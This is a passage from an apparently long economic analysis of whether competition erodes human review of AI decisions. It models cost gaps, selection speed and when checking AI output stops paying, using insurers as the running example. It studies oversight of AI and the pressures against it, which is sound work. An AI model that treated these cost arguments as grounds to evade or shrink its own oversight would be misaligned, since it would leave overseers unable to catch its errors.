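An economist who fitted the persistence equation to either market would get a λ of about 0.62 and a half-life of 1.45 years. After five years the inland market has lost 91 per cent of its oversight and the coastal market has lost none. The naive forecast is right about the inland market because profit there recovers only when an insurer drops its reviewers. A forecaster would need records of who employs reviewers to know which market is the better model for real insurers, and studies of profit persistence don't collect those records.

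A firm's λ can also shift because of events unrelated to its costs of control. One of the six companies Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner studied was Wrigley, which remained basically a chewing-gum maker throughout. Its λ was not significantly different from zero until about 1980, rose through the 1980s, and then stayed around 0.8. One tentative explanation is a large television advertising campaign. At WHX, λ was significant only in the mid-1980s, around the time of the company's bankruptcy.

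A very high λ may come from fitting the wrong equation. *The competitive environment hypothesis revisited* (2006) used fifty years of data on more than 150 US companies and allowed profits to behave differently in different subsamples. It concludes that the high persistence in standard estimates is often the result of a misspecified model. A λ of 0.93, which implies a half-life of about ten years, could therefore come from a firm whose profits switched between two patterns, neither of which had that half-life.

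### Whether persistent profits mean weak selection

Market selection shifts sales towards cheaper firms a little each year, and the shifts add up only while the cost difference lasts. If the costlier firm quickly catches up, it stops losing market share. The optimistic argument from profit persistence gets this partly backwards, because it treats differences between firms that last for decades as evidence that competition is too weak to remove the costlier ones.

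Suppose two insurers start with equal sales, and the cheaper one has a return 2 percentage points higher because it employs no reviewers. Assume both reinvest what they earn, so each extra point of return adds a point to yearly growth. If a fraction λ of the advantage remains from one year to the next, the total extra growth is 2 + 2λ + 2λ² + … = 2/(1−λ) points. The table gives the results with continuous compounding.

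| Advantage of the cheaper insurer | Total extra growth (points) | Costlier insurer's share of their combined sales |
|---|---|---|
| Fades with λ = 0.4 | 3.3 | 49% in the end |
| Fades with λ = 0.62 | 5.3 | 49% in the end |
| Fades with λ = 0.9 | 20 | 45% in the end |
| Permanent | 40 after 20 years | 40% after 20 years |
| Permanent | 100 after 50 years | 27% after 50 years |

In the example, the insurer with reviewers keeps almost half of the sales for good if the gap closes quickly, but it loses share indefinitely if the gap is permanent. Higher persistence therefore exposes a costly practice to selection for longer. The permanent rows apply to this insurer because its extra cost lasts as long as it keeps its reviewers.

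This result depends on the assumption that higher returns lead to faster growth. If the cheaper insurer paid all its extra earnings to shareholders, and customers never noticed a difference in price or service, its advantage could last fifty years without drawing a single policy from its rivals. Persistent profits are a sign of weak selection only when the profitable firms also fail to grow. The profit rate doesn't show whether they grow, because it is income divided by assets, and an insurer that loses half its customers and sells half its assets may report the same rate as before. Checking this requires data on firms' growth. According to *Systematic Differences and Random Rates*, a random walk describes that growth quite well.

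Profit data can also mislead in the other direction. If the cheaper insurer used its whole saving to cut premiums, an economist would find no unusual profit whose persistence could be measured, even though customers were leaving its rival every month.

The optimists are partly right about barriers to entry. If insurance licences are hard to obtain, existing insurers can earn high profits for a long time, and the licences keep out new companies that would operate without reviewers, so persistence and weak selection have a common cause. But a licence doesn't prevent an existing insurer from dismissing its own reviewers and taking customers from the others. Glen and colleagues point out that the persistence equation cannot separate lasting monopoly power from lasting efficiency. If the profits persist because some insurers are more efficient, a high λ means that an insurer that keeps its reviewers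 will face cheaper rivals for many years.

### Two things λ can still estimate

λ remains useful for estimating how long a firm in trouble stays below normal, as long as the forecaster includes the standing cost. Suppose lenders withdraw from any insurer whose abnormal profit stays below −3 for more than two years, and a storm costs every insurer 5 points. With λ = 0.62, an insurer without reviewers starts at −5 and gets back to −3 in about 1.1 years. An insurer whose long-run level is −2 starts at −7 and needs about 3.4 years. Both recover at the same rate, but only the one with reviewers loses its lenders. A small permanent cost can therefore close a firm that would have survived either the cost or the storm alone.

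The estimate of λ for this purpose should come from firms with losses, since they seem to recover faster than the average firm. But they may seem faster partly because firms that never recovered were left out. In the usual theory, as Gschwandtner and Hauser describe it, firms with below-average profits disappear unless they take corrective measures. The obvious corrective measure for the insurer is to dismiss the reviewers, so oversight may end even if the insurer recovers.

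λ also gives a rough idea of how quickly an advantage attracts imitators. Among the ten insurers whose reviewers cost 2 points each, the first to drop them earns 1.8 points more than the average. By the time nine have done so, each of the nine is only 0.2 points above it. In the accounts this looks like ordinary convergence, but the advantage has faded because almost everyone has copied it. At λ = 0.62, the fall from 1.8 to 0.2 would take about 4.6 years, close to the naive forecast's five.

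The actual time could be shorter or longer than 4.6 years. Luck and accounting errors also fade, which makes the measured λ lower than it would be for imitation alone, so copying an average advantage probably takes longer. But dropping reviewers is easier to copy than most advantages because it needs no patent, new product or skilled staff. Estimating how often firms decide to drop oversight, and how quickly customers leave an insurer that keeps its reviewers for a cheaper one that has none, requires separate evidence.

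## Estimating how strongly markets favour cheaper firms

How quickly an insurer with reviewers loses business depends on how much more it costs to run than its rivals and how strongly the market responds to that difference. Economists who study markets as evolving populations have a standard equation that relates these quantities, and census data on US factories provide estimates of how strong the response is.

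### The replicator equation

In the replicator equation, a firm's market share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average firm. Cantner, Krüger and Söllner (2010), in *Product Quality, Product Price, and Share Dynamics*, trace the principle to the statistician Ronald Fisher and include a parameter for the speed of selection. If the advantage is a lower cost, the equation is

ds(i)/dt = κ × s(i) × (c̄ − c(i))

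Here s(i) is firm i's share of sales, c(i) is the natural logarithm of its unit cost, and c̄ is the average of c across all firms, with larger firms counting for more. The selection response, κ (kappa), is the difference in yearly growth between two firms per unit difference in c. With κ = 0.2, a firm whose c is 0.1 below c̄, which means its unit cost is about 10 per cent below average, grows 2 per cent a year faster than the market. If it starts with 20 per cent of sales, it has 20.4 per cent a year later.

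Now suppose a market has two types of insurer, identical except that one type employs reviewers and so has a unit cost that is higher by a cost gap g. Let s be the share of sales that goes to insurers with reviewers. The average log cost is s × g above that of the cheaper type, which leaves the insurers with reviewers (1 − s) × g above the average. The equation becomes

ds/dt = −κg × s(1 − s)

The share falls slowly while there are few cheap rivals to lose customers to, fastest when the market is evenly split, and slowly again at the end. The calculation is easier with the log odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). Their rate of change is ds/dt divided by s(1 − s), so that factor cancels and the log odds fall by exactly κg every year. At a share of 90 per cent the odds are 9 to 1 and the log odds are ln 9 = 2.197. At 10 per cent they are −2.197. The distance between them is 4.39, and therefore

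years from 90% to 10% = 4.39/(κg)

With κ = 0.2 and g = 0.1, this takes about 220 years. Doubling either number halves the time. The fall from 99 to 90 per cent adds 2.40/(κg) years, or 120 in this example. During that fall, each insurer with reviewers loses share at no more than a tenth of the full rate κg, because most of its rivals bear the same cost. A legislator who watched only market shares would see little change and might wrongly expect the slow pace to continue.

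### Selection acts on total cost

The two-type case assumes that the insurers differ in nothing but their reviewers. The Price equation, which Yudkowsky used in his argument about corporations, drops that assumption:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Let z be 1 for a firm with reviewers and 0 for a firm without them, and let w be a firm's growth relative to the market's. Then z̄ is the share of business under human oversight. The covariance measures market selection, and the last term measures changes inside firms. In the earlier example of ten insurers, oversight fell from 100 to 70 per cent when three firms dismissed their reviewers, and this drop is counted in the last term. It then fell to 50 per cent as those three firms grew, and this drop is counted in the covariance.

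The covariance also picks up everything that tends to go with having reviewers. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, separate these influences. With two traits, and no changes inside firms, the average of trait 1 changes by

Δz̄₁ = β₁Var(z₁) + β₂Cov(z₁, z₂)

where β₁ and β₂ are the effects of each trait on growth with the other held fixed. If reviewers slow a firm's growth, β₁ is negative. But if well-managed firms are more likely to employ reviewers, and good management speeds up growth, the second part is positive and may be larger.

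Holm and colleagues tested this with simulated markets of 100 firms, in which one trait slowed growth and two others raised it. When the traits were uncorrelated, the average level of the harmful trait fell, by 0.38 in a typical run. They then raised the correlation between the harmful trait and a helpful one. At a correlation of 0.95, the harmful trait's average hardly fell, and in some runs it rose. They suggest that something similar happens with wages. Low labour costs and an adaptable workforce both help firms grow, but adaptability brings retraining costs, so neither average may change even though both traits affect growth.

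Reviewers could spread in the same way, at least for a while. In a hypothetical market, half the insurers are well run, which lowers their log cost by 0.20, while having reviewers raises an insurer's log cost by 0.05. Reviewers work at 80 per cent of the well-run insurers and 20 per cent of the badly run ones. All the insurers start at the same size, none changes its policy, and κ is 0.4.

| Year | Share of business under oversight |
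|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 62% |
| 60 | 54% |
| 100 | 35% |

For about thirty years, insurers with reviewers gain market share because their total costs are lower. By the end of that period, badly run insurers have lost most of their business, and the main competition is between well-run insurers with and without reviewers. The cost of the reviewers then determines which group gains share. A long rise in oversight would therefore be weak evidence that reviewers pay for themselves.

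### The response of US factories

*Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, by Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), provides the best available estimates of κ. They used about two million yearly observations of US manufacturing plants between 1981 and 2010. They compared each plant's total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) with the average for its industry that year. They then estimated how much faster employment grew over the following year at more productive plants, controlling for plant size, the year and conditions in the state. The estimates include plant closures, which were counted as very large falls in employment.

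Productivity varies widely within industries. In high-tech manufacturing, which here includes computers, medicines and aircraft, its standard deviation was about 0.40 in logarithms. A plant one standard deviation above average gets roughly 1.5 times as much output from the same inputs. If it pays the same input prices, its unit cost is 0.40 lower in logarithms, or about a third lower. Dividing the difference in growth by 0.40 therefore gives κ. For other manufacturing, the standard deviation was 0.37. Young plants in the table belong to firms less than five years old.

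| Plants | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, high-tech | 13 points, κ = 0.33 | 16 points, κ = 0.40 | 9 points, κ = 0.23 |
| Young, other | 10 points, κ = 0.27 | 9 points, κ = 0.24 | 6 points, κ = 0.16 |
| Mature, high-tech | 6 points, κ = 0.15 | 5 points, κ = 0.13 | 3 points, κ = 0.075 |
| Mature, other | about 5 points, κ = 0.14 | about 5 points, κ = 0.14 | just under 5 points, κ = 0.13 |

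The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest. Young plants respond more strongly than mature ones, perhaps because new firms are still learning how good they are. Among high-tech plants, the response in the 2000s was only a little over half what it was in the 1990s. Unproductive plants had also become more likely to survive. Decker and colleagues think it had become harder or more expensive for businesses to change their size. They draw the same conclusion in the published version, *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020). However, they fitted a smooth curve through thirty years of data. Such a curve is less reliable near its ends, and the 0.075 estimate comes from near one of them.

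An established insurer is probably more like a mature firm than a young one, which suggests a κ of about 0.075 to 0.15. New insurers built around AI might respond as strongly as young plants. But the estimates for young plants mostly describe how they fare against one another, so they aren't direct estimates of how fast a start-up takes customers from an old company.

The comparison with insurers is loose for other reasons. Decker and colleagues extended part of their study from factories to almost the whole private economy, using revenue per worker, and again found a weaker response after 2000, but they left out finance, insurance and real estate because output in those industries is hard to measure. Employment is also only a proxy for sales. Their productivity measure is based on revenue, so a plant that can charge more looks more productive. If customers paid extra for reviewed decisions,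 an insurer with reviewers could look productive in such data despite its higher costs.

### A check against US retail

US retail provides a rough check over a longer period. Decker and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that single-shop firms' share of sales fell from half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Large national chains, which are about 30 log points more productive, account for almost all of the change. The odds of a sale going to a single-shop firm fell from 1:1 to 1:2, so the log odds fell by ln 2 = 0.69 in thirty years, or 0.023 a year. Dividing by the productivity gap of 0.30 gives κ = 0.077.

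This is almost the same as the lowest factory estimate, but the match could easily be a coincidence. Decker and colleagues mention that globalisation and information technology probably helped the chains build large, efficient supply networks, so the cost gap may have widened during the period. Shoppers may also have preferred the chains for their wider range or easier parking. A shopkeeper who opened a second branch left the single-shop group without losing any customers. New single-shop firms also kept opening, which replaced some of the lost sales and would make κ look too small. The retail figure still shows that a cost advantage of about a third can coexist with slow change, since the less productive type of firm still had a third of sales after thirty years.

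### How long selection alone would take

The table shows how long insurers with reviewers would take to fall from 90 to 10 per cent of the market if none of them changed its policy. Each time is 4.39/(κg), worked out for three cost gaps at the lowest and highest factory estimates of κ. The fall from 90 to 50 per cent would take half as long.

| Cost of the insurer with reviewers | g | Years at κ = 0.075 | Years at κ = 0.40 |
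|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% higher | 0.1 | 586 | 110 |
| Twice as high | 0.69 | 85 | 16 |
| Ten times as high | 2.3 | 25 | 5 |

The naive forecast from profit persistence was that most oversight would be gone within about five years. Selection alone is that fast only if oversight makes an insurer ten times as expensive and the market responds as strongly as it did among young high-tech plants in the 1990s. With a 10 per cent gap, selection would take more than a century even with the higher κ.

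The bottom row applies the equation well beyond the data behind it. A plant one standard deviation above the average has a gap of 0.40, and κ may not be the same for a gap of 2.3. The formula also has no minimum firm size. A real insurer with 10 per cent higher costs and thin profits might run out of money long before it lost its customers at the rate in the table.

### European evidence of weaker selection

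Studies of European companies give reasons to doubt even the low estimates. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues followed 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. They split each industry's productivity growth into improvements inside firms and the movement of workers from less to more productive firms. In the median industry, this movement accounted for 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States and 6 per cent in the United Kingdom. In Germany the figure was −1 per cent, meaning workers moved slightly towards less productive firms. Dosi and colleagues had expected stronger selection in the more market-oriented American and British economies, but did not find it.

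We can convert the French figure into a rough κ. In the replicator equation, selection raises average log productivity each year by κ times the variance of log productivity across firms. In the data Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues use in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, French manufacturing productivity rose by about 8 per cent from 2000 to 2004, or 2 per cent a year. Selection's share, a tenth of that, is 0.2 percentage points a year. The standard deviation of log productivity across French firms was about 0.5, so the variance was about 0.25 and κ is 0.002/0.25 = 0.008, about a tenth of the lowest factory estimate.

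This figure is probably too low. When a struggling firm dismisses a fifth of its staff, its output per worker rises while its share of employment falls, which makes it look as if firms lose ground by becoming more productive. Dosi and colleagues also could not tell closures from missing data, and they left out firms with fewer than 20 employees. The split also depends on the method. Bottazzi and colleagues used a slightly different formula, and in their French data reallocation contributed 63 per cent when they measured firms by employment and 12 per cent when they measured them by sales.

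Dosi and colleagues then looked at sales growth firm by firm. Productivity explained 14 to 19 per cent of the variance in growth, depending on the country. Nearly all of that came from changes in a firm's productivity relative to its rivals, and almost none from its initial advantage or disadvantage.

This is a more serious problem for the forecast than the low percentages. In the replicator equation, the costlier firm loses customers every year that the cost gap lasts. If only changes matter, it loses customers when the gap opens and then keeps the rest. In the typical industry, a 1 per cent rise in productivity went with about 0.2 per cent more sales that year. Suppose an insurer's equally large rival dismisses its reviewers and halves its unit cost, so that g = 0.69. The insurer's sales would fall by about 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14 relative to its rival's. Its share of their combined sales would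 drop from 50 to 47 per cent and stay there. Under the replicator equation with κ = 0.075, the share would fall below 47 per cent within three years and keep falling.

Some of the link between changes in productivity and sales may have nothing to do with competition. When an insurer has a good year, the same staff handle more business, so its sales and its output per worker rise together. Dosi and colleagues accept that such influences could make them overestimate the effect of productivity. If so, the insurer would lose even fewer customers because of a newly opened gap.

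They suggest that productivity levels seem not to matter because each industry contains several separate markets. Hardly any buyer chooses between a Fiat 500, an Audi A4 and a Ferrari, so differences in productivity between their makers shift few customers. An online motor insurer and an insurer of art collections could likewise be in separate markets. Within each segment, the cheaper producer may still gain customers year after year. If this explanation is right, studies of whole industries underestimate κ for firms that compete directly.

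Bottazzi and colleagues' study of Italian and French manufacturers provides a partial test because it used narrower industries. Productivity still typically explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in growth. More productive firms earned clearly higher profits, but higher profits were only weakly related to growth. This supports the optimists' reading of profit persistence, in which efficient firms profit without expanding.

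A low percentage of explained variance is compatible with a κ like that of mature plants, however, because growth rates vary a great deal from year to year. Dosi and colleagues report standard deviations of about 20 points in France and 40 in the United Kingdom. A growth advantage of 5 points per standard deviation of productivity would therefore explain (5/20)², or about 6 per cent, of the variance in France and (5/40)², or about 2 per cent, in the United Kingdom. Luck would dominate growth in any single year, but over fifty years good and bad luck would largely cancel out, while a lasting cost gap would keep pushing growth in the same direction.

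Productivity should explain more of firms' growth when researchers average over several years, if luck cancels out over that time. Bottazzi and colleagues averaged over periods of four or five years, and in about half the industries the relationship between productivity and growth was no longer distinguishable from zero. But their method gave each firm its own constant, which absorbs any advantage that lasts for the whole period, so it can't show much about permanent cost gaps like those that reviewers create. Dosi and colleagues criticised the method for this reason and used one that retains lasting differences, so their finding that productivity levels hardly matter for growth is harder to dismiss.

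### Suppliers, prices and the ability to expand

A firm's own productivity is also an incomplete measure of its costs. In *Market Selection in Global Value Chains*, Mundt, Cantner and colleagues (2021) included the productivity of suppliers. Across 56 industries in 43 countries, they found that an industry's own productivity explained 12 percentage points of the variance in its growth, while the productivity of its whole supply chain explained 18. These figures don't transfer directly to companies, because the study compared national industries, where differences between individual firms average out. But an insurer also pays garages, builders and software suppliers, and if it gets their services more cheaply than its rivals do, the saving could cover its reviewers' wages.

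Customers see prices and quality, but rarely costs. Cantner and colleagues studied 635 compact car models on sale in Germany between 2001 and 2006 and rated each on what it offered for its list price, including engine power, fuel economy and luggage space. Models that offered better value had not clearly gained market share after one year, but they had after two to four years. Taken at face value, the estimates imply a response of about 3 a year per unit of value for money, several times the highest κ for factories. The result is fragile, because the effect was not significant when the value ratings were not weighted by market share. Still, it suggests that customers might leave an insurer faster than the factory data imply if it passed on the full cost of its reviewers in its premiums and buyers could easily compare them.

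Recent studies also cast doubt on the assumption that growth rises in a straight line with efficiency. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used Canadian corporate tax records and found that growth in fixed assets rose with output per worker up to a point and then fell. Industries in which productivity gaps had widened grew more slowly, by 0.06 percentage points for each 1 per cent increase in dispersion. If the same holds for sales, the cheapest insurers would not be the ones that expand fastest. However, an insurer that grew by running more software might hardly add to its fixed assets, such as buildings and machines.

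The link may be weak partly because some firms can expand more easily than others. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* attributes about two thirds of the differences in firm size within industries to differences in technology, mainly in how well firms can grow without losing efficiency, and the rest to productivity. The very largest firms are less productive than somewhat smaller ones. Apart from its cost, oversight could make it harder for a firm to expand. An insurer with reviewers has to hire and train more of them before it can take on many more customers, while one without reviewers may only need more computing power.

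Swedish evidence fits better with slow, steady selection. In *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, Kondziella (2026) found that firms of the same age became more unequal in size between 1997 and 2017. The increase was concentrated among older firms and absent among young ones, which suggests a cause that builds up over time. In his model, this pattern appears when the gap between permanently more and less productive firms widens, but not when expansion becomes cheaper or barriers to entry rise. The support is indirect because he inferred the role of permanent gaps from a model and did not measure how each firm's costs affected its growth.

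### Temporary and lasting cost gaps

Employing human reviewers creates a lasting cost gap, but many of the productivity differences behind the factory estimates were temporary. Decker and colleagues found that about 60 to 70 per cent of a plant's productivity advantage remained a year later, which implies a half-life of between one and two years.

A manager who expects an advantage to fade has less reason to hire and build, so plants probably respond less to a temporary advantage than to a permanent one of the same size. Errors in measured productivity also make the response look weaker than it is. For both reasons, κ for a lasting gap could be higher than the estimates, and selection faster than in the table.

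The time to reach 10 per cent could also be far longer than the table gives. Decker and colleagues estimated growth for plants of a given size. A productive plant that is still small has room to expand, but it may stop growing once it reaches the size that suits its costs and its market. A permanent advantage would then give it a larger market share but no further growth, much as Dosi and colleagues' results suggest. In that case the log odds would not keep falling by κg every year. Insurers with reviewers would lose some business and then settle at a smaller share, which might never fall to 10 per cent.

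## Working out what human oversight costs a firm

The cost gap to use in the replicator equation is the oversight cost gap, the difference between the costs of a firm with human reviewers and those of an otherwise identical AI-using firm without them. Most published comparisons of AI with human work instead describe the automation gap, the difference in costs between a firm that uses AI and one in which people do everything. The automation gap can be enormous, but it threatens firms that refuse to use AI. The insurer with forty reviewers already runs the same AI system as its rival, so its problem is the oversight cost gap.

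### Two firms and one formula

After a firm adopts AI, its unit cost has up to three parts. Let a be the cost of the AI, h the cost of human oversight, and k everything else, such as materials, rent and energy. A firm with oversight spends k + a + h and one without it spends k + a, so the oversight cost gap is

g = ln[(k + a + h)/(k + a)] = ln[1 + h/(k + a)]

Two invented firms show how much the result depends on k. Before AI, a manufacturer and an online service each spent 100 per unit. The manufacturer spent 60 of that on wages for work that AI can now do, such as planning and purchasing, and the online service spent 95. In this example, AI costs 5 per cent of the wages it replaces, and oversight costs 10 per cent of those wages.

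| | Manufacturer | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Other costs, k | 40 | 5 |
| AI, a | 3 | 4.75 |
| Oversight, h | 6 | 9.5 |
| Unit cost without oversight | 43 | 9.75 |
| Unit cost with oversight | 49 | 19.25 |
| Automation gap (all-human firm against AI without oversight) | 0.84 | 2.33 |
| Oversight cost gap, g | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Oversight cost gap if AI were free | 0.14 | 1.06 |

The gaps are logarithms, so they can be added. The manufacturer's automation gap of 0.84 consists of 0.71, which it saves by adopting AI with oversight, and 0.13, which it saves by then dismissing the reviewers. At the lowest US factory estimate of the selection response, 0.075, a type of firm with a gap of 0.84 falls from 90 to 10 per cent of the market in about 70 years, while one with a gap of 0.13 takes about 450 years. A forecaster who confused the two gaps would therefore be wrong by about 380 years.

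The insurer may be closer to the manufacturer than to the online service, since most of an insurer's spending goes on claims. If claims and other fixed items make up 80 of every 100 it spends, the same percentages give a = 1 and h = 2, and g is ln(83/81) = 0.024. Forty salaries can cost a lot compared with the software and still add little to the price of a policy.

### What happens as AI gets cheaper

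Cheaper AI lowers both firms' costs by the same amount, but the firm with oversight has higher costs to begin with, so the ratio of its costs to the other firm's rises. At the online service, AI and other costs come to 9.75, and oversight nearly doubles that. If AI became free, the remaining costs would be 5, and oversight would nearly triple them.

AI prices are falling fast enough for this to matter within a planning period. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. If an online service made such a switch, its AI cost would fall from 4.75 to 0.71 and its oversight cost gap would rise from 0.68 to 0.98. The manufacturer's gap would rise only from 0.131 to 0.138. A firm that always bought OpenAI's strongest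 model would save less, because the new GPT-6.2 Astra costs only 20 per cent less per token than GPT-6 Astra.

Other costs (k) limit how large g can get. However cheap AI becomes, g can't exceed ln(1 + h/k), which is 0.14 for the manufacturer and 1.06 for the online service. This ceiling rises if k falls. For example, the online service's suppliers may also adopt AI and cut their prices, and if that halved k to 2.5, the ceiling would be 1.57.

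All of this assumes that h stays the same. If the costs of AI and oversight both halved, the online service's gap would fall to 0.50, because its other costs would make up more of the total. The gap widens only when h shrinks more slowly than k + a.

There is some evidence that h can shrink. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check whether court cases meet the requirements for a judgment against an absent debtor. Reviewers who used it were 24 to 34 per cent faster on most requirements, and on some they made about half as many errors or fewer. Firms can also save by asking people to review less. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), which studied the scoring of papers submitted to an AI conference, consulting people on two or three of ten aspects came close to the accuracy of a full human review, while AI alone did much worse. If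 each aspect takes equally long, consulting people on a quarter of them would cut the cost to a quarter, and the online service's gap would fall from 0.68 to 0.22. But scoring papers is a forgiving test of selective review, because in other work an aspect that nobody checked might lead to a rare disaster.

### Measured costs of review

The most detailed measurements come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company OpenAI. It collected realistic office tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other professionals compare AI's work with an expert's. On 220 of these tasks, the expert took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a piece of work took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 did the same tasks at 1/474 of the experts' cost, or about 76 cents each.

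Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that AI was roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than human experts, but noted that this leaves out human input. When Patwardhan and colleagues included an expert who reviews every output and redoes what falls short, GPT-5 was only 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper than the expert alone. All these figures compare AI with an expert working without it. The pressure on oversight depends on how the cost of AI with review ($86.76) compares with its cost without review ($0.76), which is a ratio of 114, or a gap of 4.7 in natural logs.

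No real firm has k = 0, so none has a gap like that. Applying the same proportions to the two invented firms gives 0.30 for the manufacturer and 1.68 for the online service. Both are more than twice the earlier values, mainly because review costs 24 per cent of the expert's wage here instead of 10.

The 24 per cent is probably too high for routine use. The review times come from graders who were new to the task and were comparing at least two versions of it, and a reviewer who handles similar claims every day would be quicker. The figure is also based on someone reading every output. But it excludes the cost of correcting mistakes. Experts rated about 29 per cent of GPT-5's losing outputs as bad or catastrophic, which is at most 18 per cent of all its outputs. Redoing those by hand would add at most $64 per task.

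AI costs vary even more between studies. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) put the human price of a task at $24.79 and the AI price at $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. That is 4 to 10 per cent of the human price, compared with 0.2 per cent in GDPval. The difference matters less than the uncertainty about h, because the other costs make up most of the total when AI is this cheap.

In live operations, h can be as large as the wage that AI was supposed to save. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, and took over when it had trouble. Alibaba paid them per chat, whether the AI or the worker had written the replies. A competitor that ran the same agent unsupervised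 would have avoided that payment. At the time of the experiment, in August 2024, the agent could attempt fewer than one in ten chats, so the company had good reason to keep people supervising it.

### The cost of waiting

Review also takes time. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes for a GDPval task that took an expert 404 minutes, so without review it is 90 times faster. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that with 109 minutes of review for every output, the whole job can be at most 3.6 times faster than the expert. A faster model would hardly help, because the 109 minutes of review would remain even if the model were instant.

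The output may also have to wait for review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that review capacity does not grow just because AI agents produce more. In standard queueing theory, if work arrives at random and review times vary, the average wait for a single reviewer is the review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The table applies this formula to GDPval's 109 minutes and $86, and counts the reviewer's idle time as part of the wage bill.

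| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Wages per review | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $172 | 1.8 hours |
| 80% | $108 | 7.3 hours |
| 95% | $91 | 34.5 hours |

A firm can therefore shorten delays by paying reviewers for idle time, or save wages by making its customers wait. A team sharing one queue can achieve shorter delays with the same amount of idle time, but the firm still faces this choice. The formula can account for delay if h includes the discount customers would want for the slower service. If users of the online service would want 2 off the price, its gap rises from 0.68 to 0.78. An insurer might lose some goodwill if it takes an extra day to handle a claim for a burst pipe, while in securities trading a delay of minutes could make the service worthless.

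Slow feedback can be expensive in another way. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of verifying a task is

wage × time until the true outcome appears / reviewer's experience

A programmer sees a broken program within seconds, but an insurer may not learn for years whether it was right to accept a disability claim, and it remains liable in the meantime. An experienced reviewer can predict the outcome without waiting for it, but if a reviewer with twice the experience earns more than twice the wage, verification gets more expensive. In the model, automating junior jobs also removes the training that future reviewers need, which would push up their wages. The formula is an assumption that nobody has fitted to data, but it gives a reason to expect h to stay high for decisions where mistakes surface late.

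### Subtracting the damage that reviewers prevent

So far the formula treats oversight as pure expense. Let b be what oversight earns the firm per unit, either by preventing losses or by attracting buyers who pay more. The net oversight cost gap is then

g = ln[(k + a + h − b)/(k + a)]

If b is larger than h, the gap is negative and market selection favours the firm with reviewers.

The part of b that comes from errors is the share of outputs with a serious error, times the share of those errors that reviewers catch, times the loss each would have caused the firm. Suppose the online service's AI makes a serious error in 2 per cent of its jobs, reviewers catch three quarters of them, and each would have cost the firm 300. Then b is 4.5 and the gap falls from 0.68 to 0.41. If a better model makes a tenth as many errors, b drops to 0.45 and the gap rises to 0.66. Improvements in AI therefore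 weaken the business case for a fixed amount of review even when the price of AI doesn't change.

In GDPval, experts called about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is at most 1.8 per cent of all its outputs. If reviewers caught every one and nothing else mattered, an $86 review would pay for itself once the average catastrophic output cost the firm more than about $4,700. Patwardhan and colleagues did not estimate what such mistakes cost, but they note that the cost can be disproportionately high in some fields.

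A sensible firm would adjust its checking to the quality of the AI. Lijo models this with a result from the theory of search. If it takes m minutes on average to find an error that is there, r minutes to fix it, and c minutes' worth of trouble if it gets through, checking pays only while the AI's error rate is above

m/(c − r)

Above that threshold, the best checking time is m times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. With m = 5, r = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 0.85 per cent. The last column of the table shows the same firm if it bears only a tenth of the damage.

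| AI's error rate | Minutes of checking if the firm bears all the damage (c = 600) | Minutes if it bears a tenth (c = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

Voluntary oversight takes less time as AI improves, but the time falls slowly, because each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same 11.5 minutes. Eventually the firm stops checking altogether. Until then, errors reach customers at the same 0.85 per cent rate however good the AI is, because the firm uses the improvement to spend less time checking. A firm that bears a tenth of the damage stops checking while one output in ten is still wrong. For a legislator, this is a separate problem from competition, because that firm would dismiss its reviewers even if it had no rivals, unless the law made it keep them.

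The insurer's position is similar. If reviewers stop invalid claims that would have made up 3 per cent of payouts, and payouts are 70 of every 100 the insurer spends, the reviewers save 2.1 and cost 2. The net gap is slightly negative, so competition gives the insurer no reason to dismiss them. Reviewers who correct wrongful refusals add to the insurer's costs, because each correction leads to a payout. An insurer free to choose might well have people review approved claims and leave refusals to the machine.

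A firm also has to know its AI's error rate before it can safely stop checking. Lijo calculates that establishing an error rate below 0.85 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 352 checked outputs in a row without an error. More checks are needed when an error would do more harm. If the harm were equivalent to losing a million minutes, the firm would need to establish an error rate below about 5 in a million, which would take roughly 600,000 checks in a row without an error. In Hendrycks's story, a company removes its checks after months or years without a correction, a record that can rule out frequent small mistakes but is poor evidence against rare disasters.

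### Whether reviewers improve on the AI

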